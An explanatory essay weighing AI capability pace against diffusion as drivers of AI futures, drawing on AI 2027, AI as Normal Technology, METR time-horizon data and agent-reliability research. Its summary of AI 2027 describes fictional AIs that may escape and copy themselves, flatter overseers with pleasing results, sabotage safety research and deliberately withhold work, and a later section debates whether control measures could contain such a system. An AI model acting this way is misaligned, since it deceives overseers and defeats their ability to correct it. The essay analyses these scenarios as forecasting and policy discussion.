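# Capability pace and diffusion as rival drivers of AI scenarios

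## What AI scenarios are, and what pace and diffusion mean in them

An AI scenario describes one way artificial intelligence could develop, as a connected series of events. It covers which systems appear and when, who controls them, and how companies, governments and the public react. Researchers, companies and government planners write scenarios to prepare for futures that nobody can predict with much confidence. They disagree about the main cause of the differences between possible AI futures. Some think it is how fast the best AI systems improve (the pace-first view). Others think it is how people and organisations adopt the technology, and how institutions and investment change around it (the diffusion-first view).

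Two texts published in April 2025 framed the debate. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is a story of accelerating AI progress with dates attached. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, likens AI to electricity and the internet. Members of both teams later described what they agree on in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk.

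Three terms from that exchange recur throughout the debate. Strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, including learning and adapting, but faster and cheaper. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

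### Scenarios, forecasts and scenario sets

A forecast states what its author expects to happen, ideally with a date and a probability, so that it can be checked against events. In a scenario, each event should follow plausibly from the ones before, but the author need not think the whole sequence likely. A detailed scenario is almost bound to be wrong somewhere. For example, twenty independent steps that are each 90% likely have only about a 12% chance of all happening.

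*AI 2027* is a good example of the gap. In the story, which has not been revised, strong AGI arrives in 2027. When it was published, three of its authors had median dates of 2028, 2031 and 2031 (a median date is one the forecaster thinks is as likely to be too early as too late). The forecasts have since moved twice with the evidence, first to 2030, 2035 and 2033, as the three reported in Asterisk, and then earlier again. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" some time in 2027. This is a narrower milestone than strong AGI. It means, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI.

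A single scenario cannot show how much any one factor matters, because there is nothing to compare it with. Authors therefore write scenario sets, which are several contrasting accounts of the future built by varying a few uncertain factors. They usually start with a long list of things that might shape the outcome, then remove whatever is nearly certain, since it will be the same in every story, and whatever would change little. They keep two or three factors, give each a couple of settings, and write one story per combination. Two factors with two settings each make four stories, but three factors with three settings each make 27, which few people would read, so authors leave out some combinations.

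When pace and diffusion are the two factors, one of the four scenarios combines fast pace with slow diffusion. A few developers hold systems of extraordinary ability, while hospitals and tax offices run much as they did before. In the opposite scenario, the models barely improve, but everyone reorganises their work around the ones that already exist. The choice of factors determines much of what a set of scenarios can show. If a set varies only pace, then pace will explain every difference between its scenarios.

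### Capability pace and how researchers measure it

Capability pace is how fast the best AI systems gain the ability to do new or harder tasks, whether or not anyone outside the developer uses them. The definition therefore covers systems that are only in internal deployment, which is a developer's use of its own systems inside the company, often before or without public release.

The simplest measure is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a marking rule. Both teams in Asterisk expected AI systems to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, after which scores could not rise further and the benchmarks would stop measuring progress. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that benchmark data is only ordinal, meaning it can show that one model is better than another but not by how much. Going from 60% to 70%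 might take a small gain in ability or an enormous one. If he is right, a benchmark can rank models but cannot show how fast AI is progressing.

Composite indices deal with the first problem better than the second. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, combines many benchmarks into a single scale that remains useful when models reach the top of any one test. But a single score can obscure how well models do real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work and graded the results by hand. None met the standard the group expects of its employees. The two models at the top of the index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, have roughly equal index scores, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the real work and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher.

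Arguments about pace rely most on the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI works on them, and the AI is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it gets right. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that the AI can do everything a person could do in two hours.

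METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It then runs each AI system on every task six times and fits a logistic curve for the chance of success. With *t* for the human time, *h* for the horizon and β for how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, the curve is

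p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

At t = h the chance of success is one half. The same curve gives horizons for higher success rates. Setting p to 80% gives t = h × 4^(−1/β), so if β were 1, the 80% horizon would be a quarter of the 50% horizon. A horizon given in hours therefore means little without its success rate.

Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of leading models in 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, at around 110 minutes, and found that the frontier had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or a little over threefold a year. METR's latest figures show much faster growth. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported on 20 November 2026 that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers. Even people close to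 the data had expected slower progress. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes guessing in January that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March METR had measured one model at about 12 hours, up from a record of about five hours for a model released two and a half months earlier.

The 12-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours because METR's tasks at the time included too few long ones, and METR later warned that estimates above 16 hours on that set were unreliable. The November figures draw on longer tasks added since. The trend seems more reliable than the individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for error in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.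 But a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour estimate could mean anything from about 12 to 62 hours.

Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Measuring ability in hours partly answers Lewis's complaint about ordinal scores, since people at least understand the unit, but a straight line on METR's chart need not mean a steady gain in underlying ability.

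A bigger doubt is that, unlike most jobs, most of the tasks come with clear instructions and an answer that a computer can check. METR's November update also tried tasks that call for judgment, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). When models were asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff thought useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from index scores with data on how AI performs in real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's for the same models. The exact ratios are fragile, because if a fifth of the jobs people give an AI are impossible or hopelessly vague, no system can reach 80% on tasks of any length. The direction of the gap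 is harder to dispute, since METR also finds that AI systems do worse on messier tasks. A fast-growing time horizon is strong evidence of fast capability pace in well-specified software work, but a poor guide to how many hours of someone's ordinary job an AI could take over.

### From invention to diffusion

None of these measures counts users. For that side of the story economists have an older vocabulary, which Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on the essay, applies to AI. The talk splits diffusion into early adoption and adaptation, which makes four stages in all. An AI code editor, a program in which a language model helps to write software, goes through them like this:

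| Stage | What happens | The AI code editor | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop a method or a new ability | A language model becomes able to write working code | Benchmarks |
| Innovation | A company builds a product on it | An editor lets the model read a whole project, propose changes and run the tests | Uplift studies, which compare work with and without the tool |
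| Adoption | A person or organisation decides to use the product | A bank buys licences for its programmers | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Users and institutions change around it | The bank rewrites its rules for checking code and hires differently, and its auditors change what they ask for | Economic indicators |

Capability pace belongs to the first row. Diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, households and public bodies, covers the last two rows and includes the changes in work and rules needed to use the technology productively. Adoption is only one step in diffusion. If every programmer at the bank has a licence but opens the editor once a month, the bank has adopted the tool, but very little diffusion has occurred. Early figures in Narayanan's talk show a similar gap between adoption and use. About 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for between 0.5% and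 3.5% of work hours.

A technology can get stuck between any two rows of the table. A model that writes correct code 95% of the time is an impressive invention but a frustrating product if nobody can tell which 5% is wrong. A reliable product can still sit unused while the bank's lawyers argue over who is liable for its mistakes. Later rows can also affect earlier ones. Narayanan describes a feedback loop in which AI has to learn from use, so slow adoption also holds back innovation. His example is self-driving cars, which have taken decades to develop. In the case of the code editor, programmers' corrections to its suggestions would show the company where it fails.

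### What it means to call one factor the master driver

Hardly anyone denies that pace and diffusion both matter, in the sense that changing either one changes something. Calling a factor the master driver is a much stronger claim. It means that changing that factor, while holding the others fixed, changes three outcomes more than a comparable change in any other factor would. The outcomes are governance (whether public authorities can understand and steer what developers do), concentration (how few companies or states hold the power that AI confers) and risk (how likely and how severe the harm is).

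Some invented numbers make the difference plain. Suppose someone scores the risk in each of four stories from 0 to 10.

| | Slow pace, slow diffusion | Slow pace, fast diffusion | Fast pace, slow diffusion | Fast pace, fast diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Case B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

In case A, switching pace from slow to fast adds 5 points of risk whether diffusion is slow or fast, and switching diffusion adds 1. Pace is the main driver of risk here, though diffusion still matters. In case B, speeding up either factor adds 1 point if the other is slow and 6 if the other is fast. Most of the risk in case B comes from the combination, so neither factor is the main driver, and the question of which one "really" decides the outcome has no answer.

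The word "comparable" matters in the definition because a factor can seem dominant only because it was varied more. Pace would seem dominant, for example, in a scenario set that varied it from stagnation to superintelligence within two years but varied the time firms need to absorb the technology only from ten years to twelve. A fair test moves each factor across a range that informed people find about equally plausible. They disagree about those ranges, so part of the disagreement over master drivers is about what is plausible. The dominant factor may also differ by outcome. Pace might have the larger effect on risk and diffusion the larger effect on governance, so the full claim needs support on all three outcomes.

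### When pace is a result

So far, pace has been an input that the author sets before the story begins. Many scenarios make it endogenous, meaning it depends on events and choices inside the story. For example, criminals use a new model to shut down a power grid, and the government orders every developer to stop training larger models for six months. Pace falls because of an attack that earlier progress made possible, and later events happen at the slower pace.

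The government's order in that story is a branch point, a moment when a decision determines which of several paths events take. Had ministers decided otherwise, pace would have stayed high. Lifland and colleagues' 2027 forecast also depends on such decisions. It is made "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", but companies and governments decide whether one happens. Endogenous pace also makes it harder to say which factor caused an outcome. If public anger over lost jobs forces a pause that averts a disaster, the slower pace is the direct cause, but the anger came from the way AI had spread through workplaces.

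## The case that the pace of capability progress decides the outcome

People who hold the pace-first view accept that decisions can change how fast AI improves, but they worry that there will be very little time to make those decisions. Once AI systems do most AI research, a year of progress could take a month, and what happened next would depend mainly on who was ahead at that moment and who knew about it. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is the fullest account of this scenario, and it includes a figure for the speed of research at almost every step.

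That figure is the progress multiplier, the rate of AI research progress with AI help divided by the rate without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company achieves in one week what would otherwise take a week and a half. The multiplier includes everything that research needs, such as the time to run experiments, so an AI that writes code a hundred times faster than a person produces a multiplier far below 100.

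### From coding agents to the branch point

The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company whose rivals are three to nine months behind. In 2025 its agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, look impressive in demonstrations but are unreliable in practice. OpenBrain concentrates on models that help with AI research, because the more of its own work it can automate, the faster it can pull away from competitors in the United States and China. By early 2026 a model called Agent-1 multiplies the pace of its research by 1.5.

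This creates a security problem, because anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, has the model. Stealing Agent-1 would speed up Chinese research by nearly half, and OpenBrain has no real defence against a foreign state. China's best AI company is about six months behind, so the government pools the country's AI research and plans a theft. The wider economy changes more gradually. By the end of 2026, the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington, but the Defense Department adopts OpenBrain's models slowly because of its purchasing rules.

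In January 2027, Agent-2 raises the multiplier to 3. It might also be able to break out of the company and copy itself onto other computers. OpenBrain cites this danger as a reason to keep the model in-house, where it already wanted to use it for research. Only a small group inside OpenBrain, a few dozen American officials and many Chinese spies know what Agent-2 can do. AI 2027 thus presents the loss of public oversight as a result of fast progress. In summarizing the scenario's lessons, the AI Futures Project points out that the public is already months behind what companies have internally, and that once AI automates AI research, a few months will mean a huge gap in capabilities.

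China steals Agent-2 in February, just after the President decides against nationalising OpenBrain. The White House sends military and intelligence staff to protect the company and approves cyberattacks on the Chinese project, but they do little damage. From then on, the American lead is so short that any delay might lose it.

Agent-3 automates coding in March. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, but the multiplier only rises to 4 because experiments still take time and Agent-3 is weak at research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. By June the multiplier is 10 and most of OpenBrain's human researchers have nothing useful to add. In July the other American companies see that they can no longer compete and ask for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but they are too late because OpenBrain already has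 the President's support. The pace of progress therefore also concentrates power in one company.

White House officials become seriously alarmed in August, when the multiplier is 25. While AI was only doubling or tripling the speed of research, they could dismiss it as "the equivalent of hiring good personal assistants". Now they draw up plans to take other companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain, to bomb Chinese ones, and to negotiate a treaty. In September Agent-4 brings the multiplier to 50, or about a year of progress every week. The safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their research and asks OpenBrain to stop using it, but the evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent, the Chinese company, is two months behind. In October someone leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and a new committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to carry on or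 slow down. The scenario has a separate ending for each choice.

### What a month is worth

Two of the arguments behind this story rely on simple multiplication. Institutions react at a roughly fixed speed, so the faster AI improves, the more it changes while a legislature debates. A lead of a given number of months also becomes a larger gap in capability as progress accelerates, because the leader gets more done each month. The table uses the story's multipliers and measures everything in ordinary progress, meaning what researchers would achieve without AI help.

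| When in the story | Multiplier | Value of a three-month lead | Progress during a year spent passing a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | 4.5 months | 1.5 years |
| January 2027 | 3 | 9 months | 3 years |
| March 2027 | 4 | 12 months | 4 years |
| June 2027 | 10 | 30 months | 10 years |
| August 2027 | 25 | 75 months | 25 years |
| September 2027 | 50 | 150 months | 50 years |

Each row uses a constant multiplier, but in the story the multiplier keeps rising. If each figure holds until the next one is given, the first nine months of 2027 contain 113 months of ordinary progress, 50 of them in September. An official who assumed in January that the current rate would last would have expected 27 months.

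As the multiplier rises, a lead of the same number of months also represents a larger gap in capability, because the leader achieves more each month. DeepCent is two months behind in both August and September. At the start of August, those two months are June and July, each with a multiplier of 10, so the gap is 20 months of ordinary progress. A month later, they are July and August, and August's multiplier of 25 brings the gap to 35 months.

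The multiplier in these calculations applies only to algorithms, meaning better methods for turning computing power into performance. The authors estimate that algorithms account for about half of AI progress and additional computing power for the rest, and chips arrive no faster than before. A multiplier of 10 therefore speeds up overall progress only about fivefold. At that rate, a three-month lead equals about 15 months of progress at the earlier pace, and about five years of progress happen during the year the law takes.

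Research also gets harder as people use up the easy discoveries. The paper's example is a multiplier of 100 in a field where human researchers would have hit hard limits after five to ten years. The AI would hit the same limits in 18 to 37 days and then stall, and a rival could catch up. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Lifland says his team mistakenly treated doubled research speed as doubled progress in its first model for forecasting when automated coding would arrive.

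The multipliers may be too high. Inference Magazine's *AI 2027*, a critical review, argues that companies are much shorter of computing power for experiments than of coders. The reviewer expects a superhuman coder to speed up research by a factor of between 1.2 and 3, compared with 5 in the AI Futures Project's original forecast. The group's later *AI Futures Model* (2025) also assumes smaller gains before AI has fully automated coding. Even if research sped up only threefold, a law that took a year to write would have to deal with three years' worth of progress in algorithms, which is a serious problem for lawmakers.

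### Whether slow institutions and short leads decide the outcome

Some institutions in *AI 2027* act fast. The White House puts its own people into OpenBrain soon after the theft and sets up the oversight committee in the same month as the leak. Legislatures and purchasing departments are slow. Some rules also stay useful as AI improves. A power to shut down any data centre above a certain size would still work after ten years of progress if officials knew when to use it. In *AI 2027* most of them don't know, because OpenBrain keeps its best models secret. The argument about slow institutions is therefore much stronger when fast progress comes with secrecy.

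There is also some early evidence on whether fast progress brings the expected political reaction. In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project judged that real progress was running at roughly 70–90% of the speed in the story, but it saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects, which happens in the story at that time. Multipliers were still low, so this is weak evidence of how governments would behave at multipliers of 10 or 25, but it does show that political events can depart from the story while technical progress stays fairly close to it.

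A company or country with a lead in capability still has to turn it into power over other people. Lifland suggests that a company two months ahead during very fast progress could buy chips from its rivals, because the chips would be worth far more to it than to them, and could use its AI to lobby the government. The reviewer in Inference Magazine doubts that a small lead would let one country dominate another, since new weapons would enter a world that already has nuclear deterrence, and thinks the leaders in *AI 2027* are far too relaxed about upsetting that balance. The reviewer also concedes that believing in a decisive advantage could be enough to start an arms race, so the danger does not depend entirely on the advantage being real.

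The number of leading companies matters as well. AI 2027 has a single dominant company, OpenBrain, because OpenAI seemed to be ahead when the writing began in early 2024, so OpenBrain's dominance comes partly from an assumption unrelated to pace. Lifland told AXRP that a close race now looks more likely. He thinks this would narrow the gap between internal and public models and make it harder for one company to gain control, but could also increase the pressure to cut corners, since American companies would be racing one another as well as China. Power could therefore be distributed quite differently at the same multiplier.

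### Why safety work needs calendar time

The third argument is that finding out whether an AI is safe takes time, and a company forgoes more progress by waiting when progress is faster. People have to read what the AI did, test it in situations it does not recognise as tests, and wait for problems to appear. In April 2027 of the story, humans need several days to check one day of Agent-3's work. If a proper investigation of a new system took six months, a company that waited for it would fall six months behind at the ordinary pace. At a multiplier of 10, it would forgo five years of ordinary progress in algorithms, and a company with a two-month lead would lose first place long before the investigation finished.

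One objection is that AI could speed up safety research too. OpenBrain plans to have each generation of AI help align the next, meaning give it the goals its developers intend. In the story the plan fails because training can reward honesty only where someone can check the answer, and elsewhere it rewards whatever looks honest. Agent-3 becomes good at producing results that please its overseers, and Agent-4 deliberately holds back the research that might expose it. As the company relies more on AI to do the checking, it becomes more dependent on systems whose honesty it has not established.

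If the AIs were trustworthy, they might also speed up safety research 50-fold, and fast progress would be much less frightening. So the argument needs a second premise, that alignment is hard and failures are hard to spot. *AI 2027* does not derive this premise from pace or from a model like the ones it uses for research speed. When asked how the team decided that the AIs would be misaligned, Lifland said it was probably their median view from the beginning, and that he is "generally confused" about the chance of alignment going well. Pace determines how much time there is for safety work, but *AI 2027*'s account of how much time that work needs is much less developed than its account of pace.

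### The reply to the diffusion-first view

The diffusion-first view challenges this whole case, because a model that nobody uses for anything important cannot do much harm or good. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* responds to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. Its biggest disagreement with them is that it expects AI to begin recursively improving itself within two to ten years, after which most estimates of what AI cannot do will be irrelevant. It also disputes the claim that people will be slow to adopt advanced AI.

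Narayanan and Kapoor point to fields such as criminal justice and hospital care, where organisations still make predictions with decades-old statistics because errors have such serious consequences. The reply is that these are the most cautious users, and that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital needs meetings, a contract, technicians and training to adopt a tool for predicting sepsis, but a doctor who wants a second opinion on a treatment plan can just ask a chatbot. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year, even though some lawyers had been embarrassed by citing cases that a chatbot invented. In a survey of government employees, 51% used AI daily or several times a week.

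People also seem willing to overlook spectacular failures. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update, but the authors note that millions of people went on asking it factual questions once it was back online. They think AI spreads this easily because it is general and somewhat like a person, so it fits into existing work as a human assistant would. They also argue that hours of use don't measure AI's importance, since an official could have an AI work out a country's tariff rates in one sitting.

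These figures are good evidence that institutions cannot keep AI out of serious work, but weaker evidence that AI has changed much of that work. Only the figure for government employees includes how often people use AI, and a doctor who consults a chatbot still makes the decision and is responsible for it. If advice from AI spreads quickly while people keep the authority to act on it, both teams are partly right. The paper mentions a study that found AI made programmers less productive, and jokes that a useful tool would spread even faster. But the same study suggests that adoption can come well before any benefit.

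Their stronger point is that most of their argument depends on adoption by AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies are lightly regulated and very good at using AI, so they can use a new model for research almost at once. The Defense Department had signed $800 million of contracts with four AI companies by mid-2025, over a year earlier than in their scenario. They concede that industry faces more barriers, especially where AI needs robots and rebuilt factories. The boldest users can set the pace when one user's actions affect everyone, as with a cyberattack or a research breakthrough, but not when the benefit requires thousands of hospitals to reorganise one by one.

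The reply also rejects the "speed limits" that Narayanan and Kapoor see in AI that has to learn from the real world, such as self-driving cars. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. The reply argues that self-driving cars took decades because today's AI needs far more data than a person does, and it sees no reason why this should last. A reader's comment under the essay questions the example, since a teenager may be reusing skills of balance and movement that took evolution a very long time to produce. A bigger difficulty is that some knowledge takes time to gather, however good the learner is. A better learner might need fewer drug trials, but a trial that follows patients for five years still takes five years. To allow for unknown delays of this sort, one of the AI Futures Project's own forecasters now assumes, in a quarter of the simulation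 runs, that the step from fully automated coding to AI at least as good as top experts at almost everything takes at least six months.

This reply is in some tension with the argument about slow institutions, in which governments can't regulate fast enough to keep up. In the reply, government staff use AI every day, and AI may help to cut red tape. Both can be true, because an official can open a chatbot without asking anybody, while a law needs a majority. But if AI can make bureaucracies faster, their response time isn't fixed, and the year in the table could shrink.

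### What the authors do not claim

Many readers took the title *AI 2027* as a confident prediction. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that 2027 was the authors' most likely year for AGI and that their medians were later. A forecast's most likely year and its median differ when it has a long tail of later dates. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% each to 2029 and 2030, and spreads the rest over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%.

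The authors also have less confidence in the later parts of the scenario. They mostly extended existing trends through the end of 2026, but the events of 2027 depend on how much AI speeds up AI research. They thought it plausible that these events would unfold up to about five times slower or faster. At the slow end, the year's events would take five years, enough time for Congress to pass a law and then amend it. They also consider many of the details individually unlikely. Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AIs develop. The timing is most uncertain between automated coding and superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast* assumes a superhuman coder in March 2027, yet its range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

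## The case that diffusion and institutions decide the outcome

The diffusion-first view is compatible with rapid AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, describe a long causal chain between a gain in capability and its effect on society. They think benefits and dangers both appear at the end of this chain, when people use AI, so governments should worry less about how fast models improve and more about how organisations deploy them. By "normal" they mean that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. They expect it to change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, over decades.

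The evidence that counts for or against this claim is how quickly workplaces and institutions change, not whether a new model is weak or a breakthrough. Interest in the original essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, but Narayanan and Kapoor replied that anyone the release had persuaded had probably misunderstood them.

### A speed limit at every stage

In this model, invention, innovation, adoption and adaptation each have their own speed limit. Herding around popular ideas slows invention. AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and one design, the transformer, has now dominated for most of a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an analysis of over a billion citations, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. If so, AI systems that write thousands of papers might add little. The AI Futures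 Project agrees that conformity could hold research back one day, but points out that AI research is moving very fast by every available measure.

Innovation is slowest where mistakes cause serious harm. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took decades because developers had to expand road testing gradually to avoid endangering people.

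At the adoption stage, people have to learn what a tool is good for and whether to trust it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. Safety concerns slow adoption further. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Some barriers to adoption, however, are just poor product design, which a company can fix quickly. Use of thinking models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically.

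Adaptation is the slowest stage, because many people have to change together. Factories took about 40 years to reorganise around electric power. American air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the problems this causes are obvious. Narayanan thinks this stage takes decades and has hardly begun for AI, even in software.

On this view, capability pace matters little because invention takes up only a small share of the time needed to reshape an industry. Suppose, for illustration, that a new ability takes two years to invent, two to turn into a product, four to catch on and sixteen to reshape an industry, or 24 years in all. If invention becomes ten times faster, the total falls only to 22.2 years. The stages overlap in practice, so adding them up is crude, but faster invention still makes little difference to the total as long as AI speeds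 up only that first stage.

New models reach the public almost instantly, so Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment from diffusion. They think AI feels like a tsunami because everyone has to decide what to do about each new ability the day it appears, whereas people had years to get used to the internet because computers were expensive. They also distrust surveys that lump all uses together. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, but that included transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

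### The gap between capability and reliability

In this view, benchmarks overstate how useful AI is. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam mostly rewards remembering and applying the law, which language models do well, and lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, which Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, quotes their general rule that the easier a task is to measure, the less likely it is to resemble real professional work.

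Accuracy scores have another weakness. An agent that is right 70% of the time might solve the same 70% of tasks on every attempt, in which case a company can safely hand it those tasks. Or it might have a 70% chance on each task, in which case nobody knows when it will fail. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, devised a score that separates the two cases. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is

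(2p − 1)²

This score is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. The two agents have the same accuracy, but the first scores 1 and the second scores 0.16.

The Princeton team tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026. It used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that browse the web and handle files, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, after dropping 24 others that contained errors. The team measured four aspects of reliability, including consistency, with twelve metrics.

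| Aspect | How the team tested it | Results for newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times | Little improvement, and small models often do as well as large ones or better |
| Robustness | Reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed data formats | Most models cope with faults and new formats, but many still stumble over rewording |
| Predictability | Asked each agent how confident it was in its work | Confidence matches average success better, but on GAIA it is no better at showing which answers are wrong |
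| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules and judge the harm | Far fewer violations, with wrong charges and refunds still the most common |

In a July 2026 keynote to the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan estimated that overall reliability had improved by "five or ten percentage points" over about 24 months, while accuracy had risen sharply. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

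Some of this is due to how the team built its overall score. The score excludes safety, which clearly improved, because an average could hide rare disasters. It includes the tests with faults and new formats, on which most models were already near the maximum. The study also covers only two benchmarks, with one agent setup on each, and its newest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than today's best. The consistency results are more informative than the overall score. An agent that completes a task once may well fail when it tries the same task again, and two years of progress have changed that little.

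Unreliable agents can still be very useful to someone who checks their work. Rabanser and colleagues think this is why coding assistants spread so widely, since a programmer reviews the code before it goes live. When an agent issues refunds on its own, nobody checks them first. Narayanan says that, for now, an agent can be general-purpose, work where the stakes are high, or run without human oversight, but it can do only two of the three at once. A general-purpose agent in a hospital therefore needs a person to oversee it.

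How strongly this supports the diffusion-first view depends on who can fix the problem. Narayanan lists reliability among the barriers that no new model will remove. But Rabanser and colleagues suspect that safety and the match between models' confidence and their success improved because developers trained for them. If developers can also train for consistency, they will close the gap themselves, and faster capability progress may help them close it sooner.

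### Learning from use

Like self-driving cars, other AI systems have to learn from use. AI has already learned from most of what people have put on the internet, and much of what it still lacks is not written down. Companies keep some of it as trade secrets, and much of it consists of habits that an experienced nurse or lawyer could not easily explain. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy often requires experiments on people, and societies will not let AI developers run those as fast as they like. Each generation of AI would therefore have to wait until enough people had used the previous one.

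The AI Futures Project, which expects AI to learn much faster, points out that ChatGPT already has a few hundred million conversations a day that it could learn from. But many of these conversations end before the result is known. A doctor may ask about a treatment and never report whether the patient recovered. The argument from slow feedback is weakest for programming, where tests pass or fail within seconds, and the pace-first view expects the acceleration to start there.

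### Keeping people in control

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge of AI, and this to become a large part of what people do for a living. Narayanan compares future knowledge workers to crane operators, who decide what goes where while the machine does the lifting. They don't want a human to approve every decision, because the human would soon start approving decisions without checking them. They favour the methods that engineers already use for other dangerous systems. Auditors test an AI before release, monitoring software tracks what it does in use, circuit breakers stop it when it exceeds set limits, and it gets access only to what it needs for its job. They think companies will pay for these controls because a badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable.

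The AI Futures Project accepts that control is a good way to buy time while AI is roughly as capable as people, but doubts that it would contain a much more capable system that was working against its owners. It compares the problem to espionage, where an intelligence agency with excellent computer security still worries about spies among its staff, because someone with inside access and a powerful sponsor can get around almost any rule. Narayanan and Kapoor's methods work best if AI fails by accident, but its goals also matter if it fails on purpose.

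Narayanan answers in the keynote that people should never let things get that far. He argues that a world in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people would already be a catastrophe for human dignity and democracy, whether or not the AI had good goals. This is an argument about what people ought to do, and it is less reassuring because companies that keep humans in charge might lose to those that don't.

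### Resilience as the aim of policy

If harm happens at the point of use, governments can prepare for it there. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they propose defences that work whether or not an attacker uses AI. Governments would pay for AI-assisted security testing at schools, hospitals and power grids, and offer rewards for reporting flaws, not only in tech companies' products. They would also screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials to guard against biological attacks, since an attacker needs equipment and practical skill as well as information.

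People who think diffusion and institutions decide the outcome find some grounds for optimism in software security. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find flaws at a scale no human could match. Defenders used these tools too, with better access to their own systems than attackers had, and software became safer. But the transition was rough, and for a while 15-year-olds could bring down some of the largest websites.

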